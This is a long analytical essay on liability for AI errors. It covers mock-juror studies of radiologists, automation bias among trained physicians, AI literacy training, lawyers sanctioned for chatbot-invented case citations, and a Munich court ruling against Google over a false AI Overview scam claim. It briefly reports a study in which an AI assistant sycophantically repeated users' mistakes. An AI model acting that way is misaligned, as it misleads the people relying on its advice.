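The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The harsher judgment in the last case is partly reasonable, because a correct warning gives the radiologist a better chance to prevent the harm. The warning helps less if most of the AI's warnings are false, because a careful radiologist will then dismiss most of them, including an occasional correct one. Bernstein thinks jurors often assume AI is always right, and says people who know about its errors sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it.

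Jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they learned about the AI's limits. Public education about AI could therefore protect users from unfair blame, even if training the users themselves makes them easier to fault. But it would have to reach the people who judge those users, and a defence lawyer with an expert witness and reliable error rates might reach them more effectively than a national campaign.

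Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who wrongly overruled an AI that had correctly flagged a brain scan. Nearly 75 percent thought the radiologist had breached the duty of care if the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. A second look is a sign of care, so jurors had a good reason to be more lenient. But a hospital often decides whether its staff have time for a second look, so an employer's choices can affect how much blame an employee receives.

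Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because the legal risk is too great, and that patients will then undergo unnecessary scans and tests. If he is right, blaming users for overruling a machine would encourage automation bias, which AI training is supposed to reduce.

### Measuring a person's contribution

Blame ratings would be easier to assess if there were an independent measure of how much the human contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed one based on information theory. For a system that recommends one of two actions and leaves the choice to a person, the formula is:

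Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's action and Y is the system's recommendation. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has 0. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation. The ratio is the share of the person's behaviour that the recommendation does not predict.

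Suppose a reviewer handles 100 applications, and an AI system recommends approving 50 and rejecting 50. The reviewer follows 45 of the 50 recommendations to approve and 45 of the 50 recommendations to reject. The reviewer approves 50 applications altogether, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know a recommendation, there is a 90 percent chance that the reviewer follows it, and the remaining uncertainty is:

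H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The reviewer's responsibility is about 47 percent. It would fall to about 14 percent if the reviewer followed 49 of every 50 recommendations, and to zero if the reviewer followed them all.

In Douer and Meyer's model of a rational user who has the same goals as the system's designers, the human's share falls below 20 percent once the system is more than twice as good as the human at telling the two kinds of case apart. They conclude that a human kept in the loop may have little influence, and that the law may still hold that person fully liable.

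The measure is of little use for deciding whether someone deserves blame for a particular error. A reviewer who overrides the system at random gets a high score without preventing any harm, while a conscientious reviewer gets zero if they examine every case but always agree with a system that is always right. The measure also averages over many decisions and assumes that the person and the system do not change over time. Douer and Meyer intend it mainly for people who design systems or write policy. An injured person's lawyer could use it to argue that a company's human review changed almost nothing, but a court could not use it to decide whether a pharmacist should have caught one wrong dose.

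### Measured and perceived responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed what an automated system had decided. The task was harder for half the students, and each student worked with both a more accurate and a less accurate system. The table compares the share the model predicted for an ideal user, the share calculated from the students' actual choices, and the students' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of their contribution.

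| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Student's own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The less accurate students interfered far too much with the better system. They would have made better decisions if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light. This is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that more human involvement is not always safer.

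The students nevertheless judged their contributions fairly well. Their ratings rose and fell with the measured shares, and their ratings of another person's responsibility followed a similar pattern. Beckers and colleagues' participants, by contrast, recognised that drivers had lost some of their ability but blamed them anyway. Having done the job themselves may have helped the students. Their question was also easier, because nobody had been hurt and most of the items asked how much they had relied on the system.

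In one item, students did rate whether a human who uses the system "remains responsible for the classification process". The less accurate students gave an average rating of 4.3 out of 7 for the better system, although according to the model they should have contributed only 12 percent. People can apparently see that someone contributes little and still think the person is responsible, perhaps because they regard responsibility as part of the job.

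### Whether training or a warning would increase blame

A direct test of the effect of AI literacy mandates would keep the machine's error and the user's control the same and change only whether the user had received training or a warning. Awad and Levine, Beckers and colleagues, Lima and colleagues, and the radiology researchers did not make that comparison. Beckers and colleagues mention driver training as a possible improvement, but say it is not yet known whether it would change whom the public blames.

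People would probably blame trained users more. Participants criticised drivers for what the manual should have taught them, and a training certificate is better evidence of knowledge than having a manual. Under Alicke's model, people who resent a user for ignoring a lesson may also exaggerate how easily that user could have prevented the harm.

But training could also reduce blame. Both radiologists made the same mistake, but jurors were more forgiving of the one who looked at the scan twice rather than once, because that radiologist had taken more care. They might also see completing a course as taking care, especially if the user had volunteered for it.

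A useful experiment would also compare a general course on AI errors with a lesson on the specific error that occurred, and vary whether the user had enough information to spot it. If people blamed users equally after either kind of training, that would be strong evidence that training can shift blame without giving users more control. If they blamed only users who had learned about the specific error and could have spotted it, the usual objection to AI literacy mandates would be much weaker.

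### From vignettes to real courts

Most participants in these experiments read a short text alone, whereas a juror hears witnesses, sees documents, receives instructions from a judge and argues with other jurors. Awad and Levine acknowledge that emotional details and other people's opinions can change how people judge real accidents. They point out that hypothetical stories are worst at predicting how people would act themselves, and may be better at predicting how they judge others. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but we still don't know how large the effects would be in court.

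The rating scales also differ from a jury's task under comparative fault. A participant can give both the driver and the manufacturer 70 points out of 100, but a jury has to divide 100 percent between them. The mock jurors in the radiology studies judged only the radiologist, so their answers don't show how they would have split the fault with the AI's developer. The scales also didn't measure how much participants wanted to punish a company separately from how much fault they assigned to it. The *Benavides* jury put most of the fault on the driver but still punished Tesla heavily.

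In much of Europe, professional judges decide such claims without a jury. They may be better than jurors at setting aside a first impression, and they have to give reasons that a higher court can review. But they also know how the accident ended, and that may still influence their judgment.

The experiments may matter more for cases that settle than for those that reach a verdict. Most malpractice claims in the United States end in a settlement, which is one reason the radiology researchers used invented lawsuits. Lawyers on both sides base a settlement partly on what they expect a jury to do. If they expect jurors to blame a radiologist who overruled a correct AI, the radiologist's insurer will probably pay more, whether or not a real jury would have done so.

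## Physicians trained in AI who still followed its errors

Jurors would have some justification for blaming a trained user more than an untrained one if the training had made that user better at catching an AI system's errors. Medicine is a good field for testing whether training does this, because researchers can write cases with known diagnoses and plant wrong advice in them. In the studies so far, general knowledge of AI has given people limited protection against such errors. Practice on a task, quick feedback and alerts about specific mistakes have worked better, though often only modestly.

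### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without errors. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

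Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Their rubric gave credit for a good list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The researchers also counted how often each participant's first choice of diagnosis was correct.

| Measure | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
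|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received sound advice in three of the six cases. If the whole loss came from the other three, the physicians given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on those. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice, since only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

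The trial was small, and the patients were fictitious. A real patient might have come back with new symptoms, or a colleague might have questioned the diagnosis. The errors were also unusually common. In a hospital where the AI is nearly always right, physicians would see fewer wrong recommendations but have less reason to suspect each one.

The trial's main limitation as evidence about AI literacy mandates is that every participant had taken the course. The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by a chatbot's errors after 20 hours of training, but untrained physicians might have done even worse. It also doesn't show that physicians would be better off without the chatbot, since both groups had access to one.

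The 58 participants in an earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, were also trained in AI and worked in Pakistan. They scored 71.4 percent with a chatbot and 42.6 percent without one. But the chatbot alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they had apparently ignored or misused some good advice. Trained physicians therefore relied on the chatbot too little in this trial and too much in the later one. A course that only made them more suspicious would have helped with over-reliance but worsened under-reliance.

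### Medical experience as a protection

Job expertise may protect people from AI errors more than knowledge of AI does. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

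Radiologists with years of experience reading mammograms were more than twice as likely as less experienced ones to resist a wrong AI suggestion, but even the best group followed it more than half the time. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students who had received training identified AI errors with only 56 percent accuracy.

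People who resist bad advice may also resist good advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compared a dermatology task for professionals with an art task for non-experts. Misleading AI advice reduced accuracy from 51.0 to 43.9 percent in dermatology and from 51.2 to 34.0 percent in art. The non-experts who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Some of them probably ignored the AI whether it was right or wrong. A test of AI training that includes only wrong advice would give high scores to people who do this, so a fair test has to include correct advice as well.

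### Whether AI literacy makes people overconfident

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, they solved about 13 but thought they had solved 16.5. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more. The same pattern appeared in a second study of 245 ChatGPT users, even though the researchers offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

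The correlations were about 0.2, so technical understanding accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI, so people with a high opinion of themselves would tend to score high on both self-rated knowledge and overestimation. Nobody received training, so the study can't show that a course would make people overconfident. In the second study, people who worked without ChatGPT also overestimated their scores by about four problems.

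People who use AI are not always overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants on average did slightly better on a final test than they had predicted, whether or not they had used AI. Feedback on their own thinking made them hand less work to the AI, but it did not significantly improve their predictions.

The work of Fernandes and colleagues suggests that employers should not accept a worker's confidence, or a questionnaire about AI knowledge, as evidence of skill. A lawyer trying to prove that a physician should have known better should be equally careful with such evidence.

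### Phishing training at a US hospital system

Employers have much longer experience with another kind of mandatory training, which teaches staff to recognise phishing emails that try to trick them into clicking a harmful link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent them ten different fake phishing emails, usually one per person each month.

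The study covered two kinds of training. One was an online cybersecurity course that all employees had to take every year, much as Texas now requires for AI. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and whether they clicked on a fake link. Those who had completed it within the past month did about as well as those who had last completed it more than a year earlier. This result is discouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The study had no group that had never taken the course, so it can't rule out that the course taught people something they remembered permanently.

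The second kind was a short lesson that appeared when someone clicked on a fake link. This time the hospital system did assign people randomly, either to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered far more, since under 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a notice about vacation policy.

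More than half of the lesson sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson, with questions to answer, were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who received one but did not finish it. Existing differences between people who finish lessons and people who don't may explain part of that gap, although people who finished a static page showed no similar improvement.

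The comparison with AI is imperfect because a phishing email is an attack designed to avoid suspicion, while most AI errors are accidents, and physicians probably pay more attention to a diagnosis than office staff pay to their email. But annual online courses are what many employers will use to satisfy an AI literacy mandate. Ho and colleagues suggest that hospitals might get more for their money from technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine website. Such a password manager is an engineering control in the CDC's hierarchy, and it protects even an employee who has fallen for the email.

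### Training and design that improved people's judgment

A two-hour workshop changed how French pupils aged 13 to 15 used chatbots (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*). The 76 pupils who attended learned how chatbots work and fail, then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and 40 untrained pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

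| Result | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting one | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils accepted good prompts about as often as the others and judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, so they were not simply rejecting more of everything. Unlike the physicians' trial, this study had an untrained comparison group. But the school assigned whole classes to groups according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru (2025) in which a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

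Practising with AI can also improve people's own skill at the underlying task. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants who had AI assistance only during training later reached 71.0 percent accuracy on their own, compared with 67.8 percent for those who never had AI. Those who trained with AI and then worked alone also found a slightly larger share of the cancers than those who trained alone and then worked with AI. These differences are small, but a person who can diagnose cancer better unaided is also in a better position to notice when an AI is wrong.

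*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI Consult during clinicians' ordinary work in Kenya. The tool reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert for a possible serious mistake. Clinicians with the tool made about 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. They also set off fewer alerts over time, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes. OpenAI, which took part in the study, has an obvious interest in the result. The study shows that specific, immediate feedback can teach clinicians, but not that they became better at catching the AI's errors, since the AI was checking their work.

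Immediate feedback can help people judge an AI too. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received the right answer after every round and learned within a few rounds to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on an inaccurate one. But people who take a chatbot's advice on money or diet may wait months to find out whether it was good. A hospital could shorten the wait for its physicians by showing them past cases in which later tests had settled the diagnosis.

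Better interfaces have had mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people stop and think before accepting an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People were best at telling whether the AI's work contained errors when the prompts concerned its assumptions. They did worse with "what if" prompts than with no prompts, although not all differences between groups were statistically significant.

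*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an interface can seem to improve people's judgment without helping them catch errors. The AI in that experiment was right 75 percent of the time. With one interface, participants followed 67.8 percent of its correct advice and overrode 43.8 percent of its wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4 percent of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4 percent of the wrong advice. Their overall accuracy was about 62 percent with the first interface and 67 percent with the second, mostly because they trusted the AI more with the second, and it was usually right. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would prefer the second interface, though its staff might catch fewer of the errors that could injure a patient.

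In the more successful methods, people made a decision like the one they would face later, learned fairly soon whether they had been right, or had their attention drawn to a particular weakness while they could still act on it. The length of training mattered less, at least across these very different studies, in which the pupils had two hours and the physicians had twenty.

### The medical boards' position

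In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline physicians in the United States, adopted a policy on AI in clinical practice. It holds the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and accountable for any harm that results. Under the policy, a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why and be prepared to defend the decision.

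The policy does not bind individual boards or decide malpractice claims, which are a matter for the courts. But a board can suspend a physician's licence, and the physician can't pass that penalty on to an insurer or employer.

There are good reasons for the federation's position. Patients need someone who will answer for their treatment, and physicians have always been responsible for how they use other tools. A physician who had to explain every diagnosis might also rely less on the chatbot. But the comparison with other tools is limited. If a laboratory reports the wrong potassium level, a physician should notice that the number does not fit the patient, but is not expected to repeat the laboratory's work. An AI that recommends a diagnosis has done part of the physician's own reasoning, and checking it properly can mean doing that reasoning again.

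The federation also wants developers to help physicians understand when and how to use their tools, and hospitals to provide training and reports on each tool's performance. But medical boards have no power to discipline developers or hospitals, so if a physician makes a mistake because both ignored this advice, the board can punish only the physician.

### Contracts that leave hospitals with the cost

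Software companies often use contracts to limit what they might owe a hospital. A contract may disclaim any promise that the software is accurate, cap the company's liability, or require the hospital to indemnify the company, which means reimbursing it for other people's claims.

Suppose the hospital with the faulty dosing system pays $200,000 a year for it, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. If the injured patient wins $1.5 million from the hospital, the hospital can recover at most $200,000 from the developer. The patient can still sue the developer directly, because the patient never signed the contract. But if the contract also requires the hospital to indemnify the developer against such a claim, the hospital may have to reimburse the developer for whatever the patient wins in that suit.

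Such terms are older than the current generation of AI. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described in the medical journal *JAMA* how health software contracts protected vendors even when their products contributed to harm and staff had followed the instructions. The vendors argued that they did not practise medicine, so clinicians should identify the errors. A task force of the American Medical Informatics Association later called it unethical for vendors to disclaim responsibility for defects in this way. In 2024, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford University advised hospitals to watch for similar terms when they license AI and to bargain for better ones.

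Developers can reasonably argue for some limits on their liability, because they can't control how a hospital uses a tool and, without a cap, one large claim could bankrupt a small company. A hospital that carries more of the risk also has a reason to test the software before buying it and can ask for a lower price. But a very low cap leaves most of the cost of a fault with the hospital, which can test the software but usually can't repair it.

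These contracts do not make individual physicians liable, but they can affect whom a hospital blames. Many American physicians are not employees of the hospitals where they work, and hospitals are often not liable for those physicians' negligence. A hospital that can recover little from the developer therefore has a financial reason to argue that the physician should have caught the error.

### What a clinician needs in order to catch an error

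To catch an AI system's errors, a clinician needs general knowledge of AI, information about the errors that particular system makes, and time to check. A literacy course can provide the general knowledge. Clinicians can reasonably be expected to learn that chatbots sound confident when they are wrong, and one who has refused to learn even that deserves some blame. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had this knowledge, but the researchers had planted the errors, so the physicians could not have learned from the course where to look.

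Information about a particular system's errors is more useful because clinicians can act on it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) found that when people gave an AI assistant their own ranking of items needed for survival, its advice often repeated their mistakes. The more mistakes it repeated, the worse people's final rankings were. A physician who knows that a chatbot does this can ask for its diagnosis before mentioning their own. Someone who knows only that AI makes mistakes might take the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion.

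The developer usually has the best information about a system's errors, and the hospital can collect more once it starts using the system. An individual physician sees too few cases to work out, for example, that a tool misses more fractures in children than in adults. The mock-juror studies of radiologists suggest that this information can also protect physicians in court. A US bill called the RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits only if they disclosed this information.

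The employer mostly controls how much time clinicians have to check the AI's output. In the earlier Pakistani trial, physicians took about ten minutes per case with or without the chatbot, so using it properly did not make them significantly faster. A hospital that buys such a system and then books more patients per hour is assuming that its physicians will check less. The pharmacist who approved two hundred doses would have had less than two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour shift, and much of the shift would have gone to other work. Extra time alone would not have been enough to check the doses properly, because the screen did not show the patient's weight.

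The medical boards' rule is fair to a physician who has been trained, has been told of the system's known weaknesses, and has time to check for them, but still accepts a wrong answer. If the developer has not disclosed a known weakness, or the hospital has left no time to look for it, a training certificate is very weak evidence that the physician could have prevented the harm.

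## Who can check an AI answer: lawyers' false citations and Google's AI Overviews

A physician may have to repeat much of a diagnosis to check an AI system's answer, but a lawyer who suspects that a chatbot has invented a court case can look it up. Judges have therefore readily held lawyers responsible for false citations. Google relied on a similar idea when two publishers took it to court over false claims in its AI search summaries, arguing that users know they should not blindly trust what an AI writes. A Munich court rejected that defence in May 2026. The people harmed in that case were not the ones reading the summaries.

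### From *Mata v. Avianca* to Formal Opinion 512

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to search for precedents, and the brief they filed in a New York federal court relied on cases that did not exist. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases and said so. Mata's lawyers stood by them and gave the judge supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), a public database of court decisions about such errors, lists ten pieces of fabricated case law in this case. On 22 June 2023, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

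The lawyer who used ChatGPT said he had not known it could invent cases. That was believable in early 2023, and an hour of AI training might have prevented the mistake. Willison (2025), who wrote about the case at the time, had hoped the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against repeating it.

Two years later, the High Court in London dealt with two similar cases together in *Ayinde*. In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had not checked it. The judges found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on his client for legal research. They referred the lawyers to their regulators, said that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers'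 chambers to take practical measures.

In Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee told lawyers that professional competence includes a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can do and where it fails. This is an AI literacy mandate for a whole profession, although the opinion is advisory and states decide on discipline. The committee also told managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI, and said that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task.

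For a lawyer, looking up every citation probably matters more than understanding how chatbots work. Looking them up keeps invented cases out of a filing even if the lawyer knows nothing about the technology, while a lawyer who understands it well might still file one without checking.

### Why few people object to a duty on lawyers

A legal database or a free website can show in about a minute whether a case exists. Finding out whether it supports the argument takes longer because someone has to read it, but lawyers had to read the cases they cited long before chatbots existed. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires whoever signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. Mata's lawyers could have looked for all ten invented authorities in less than an hour, at five minutes each. They also had sources independent of ChatGPT, whereas the pharmacist approving AI-calculated doses had only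 a screen that left out the patient's weight.

The people hurt by a false citation are usually in a worse position to catch it than the lawyer who filed it. The client hired a lawyer to avoid doing legal research. The opponent can search for the case, but has to pay for the time. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case as a sanction. The judge later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. That order made the lawyer who should have checked the citations pay for the checking, although ending a case can also hurt a client who did nothing wrong.

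Courts have also paid some attention to how much control each lawyer had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken their professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but still took responsibility.

Several judges have based the penalty partly on what lawyers did after someone noticed the error, which lawyers fully control. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 sanction and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado lawyer found the false citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day but did not have to serve most of it. The intern came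 close to being a moral crumple zone, except that the person escaping blame would have been the lawyer rather than a machine's manufacturer.

The duty to check also covers specialised legal research tools that lawyers pay for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17 to 33 percent in tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Those products have probably changed since the tests. But in April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, another appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the company behind the legal research database Westlaw. The judges warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

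### Whether sanctions have reduced the problem

By 10 October 2026, Charlotin's database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill. The worldwide total was about three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported in late December. US decisions involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, counted 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by early September.

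These figures count decisions, and some of them contain only a warning. Of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a financial penalty or an award of legal fees, with some decisions in both groups. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was about $110,000. Some recent penalties have been more severe. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. In November, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) described a ban over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes.

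Sanctions have not stopped lawyers from filing false citations, and it is hard to tell whether they have slowed the increase, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. If lawyers' use of AI has grown faster than the number of decisions, the average AI-assisted filing may have become more reliable. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for, so part of the rise may reflect better detection. Still, the number of decisions rose from 14 to 361 in two years, which suggests that a few well-publicised fines were not an effective deterrent.

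General AI training has not reliably prevented these errors either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief that attributed invented quotations to real cases. When he learned of the problem, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

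If the training helped persuade the court to spare the firm, it moved liability from the employer to an individual. But the result seems fair here, because the lawyer could have opened the cases at any time and had a second chance after someone told him exactly what was wrong.

Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they overwhelmingly came from solo practices and small firms. Such lawyers may have no colleague to review a brief and less access to expensive databases. Looking up a case can be free, so these limits don't excuse citing one that nobody has looked up. But they suggest that making checking easier might help more than larger fines.

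### What happened to the developers

In all these cases, the courts penalized people who had filed or signed the documents. A court punishes misconduct by the people who appear before it, and the chatbot's developer is not one of them. A lawyer could sue the developer to recover the money, but would have to explain why they didn't check the citations when they had a professional duty to do so and had probably seen a disclaimer.

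Because courts focus on the lawyer, they also collect little information about the products. The database lists the AI tool as "Implied" in 321 of the 587 US decisions involving lawyers and as "Unidentified" in 145. Only 117 entries name a tool. ChatGPT appears most often, which may reflect how many people use it. After more than three years of these cases, nobody can tell from the decisions which products are most likely to invent a precedent. Aviation investigators, by contrast, would want to know which instrument had failed even if the pilot was clearly at fault.

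Developers can do part of the checking too, because software can compare a citation with a list of real cases. Charlotin has built a tool that does this. A developer could run a similar check before a chatbot displays a citation, and a court could run one when a lawyer files a brief. Neither check would reliably show whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, so the lawyer would still have to read the case. But both would catch the most obvious inventions, even if a busy lawyer forgot their training.

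### The false scam warning in Munich

AI Overviews are short texts that Google's AI generates and displays above the ordinary search results, with links to other websites. In January 2026, a search for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The overview listed features of the alleged scam, including subscription traps and bills for services such as company listings, sent after supposed telephone calls that never took place. It also included advice for readers on what to do. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the shop's name.

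The AI had mixed up the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with other companies, though none of the linked pages connected them to those companies. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the first source in both versions of the overview was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers complained again through its online form. On 10 February, the search still produced similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, so Google's system could evidently distinguish the two.

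On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. The publishers had asked for an injunction, so the court did not decide whether Google owed them compensation. They lost on two claims. The first, about working with a debt collector, was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The second did not appear in either overview.

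German law had long treated search companies as indirect participants in other people's wrongs. They had to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation, because they could not be expected to investigate every page on the internet. The Munich judges decided that this rule did not fit AI Overviews, because Google's system generated its own text, with its own structure, and included claims that none of the sources contained. Only Google could influence the algorithms, and it could compare the overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone.

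The judges added that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to hold responsible, because the websites Google had linked to had never made the false claims.

### Why the court rejected the "users can check" defence

Google argued at the hearing that users can follow the links and know that "AI-generated information should not be trusted blindly" (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). The judges accepted that this might be true but considered it irrelevant, because whoever makes a statement is normally still liable for it even if a reader could disprove it with more research.

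The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts recognise that many people read only the headlines, so a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview is complete enough to make sense without its sources, and the judges found nothing in this one to suggest it was unreliable. PPC Land notes that Google labelled the text as AI-generated, but a label identifying the author is a weak warning that a particular accusation may be false. The judges also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link before believing it.

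This reasoning would hold even if every reader had taken an excellent course on AI. The publishers would still have depended on strangers to use what they had learned when those strangers had little reason to. Someone who sees a scam warning about a bookshop can buy the book elsewhere in seconds, so a false warning loses the shop a sale but does the reader almost no harm. A more cautious reader might even avoid the shop because the overview could be right.

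The links do not always help readers who follow them. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi, which found that the overviews answered 91 percent of questions correctly, but that the linked sources did not support 56 percent of the correct answers. A reader who finds no support in the sources therefore can't conclude that an overview is wrong. In the Munich case, a reader would have had to confirm that two companies were unconnected, which is harder than finding out whether a court case exists.

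After the ruling, Google repeated its defence that "people can dig deeper and verify" and said that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* reports that the company described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors" and announced that it would appeal. The judgment was preliminary and not yet final.

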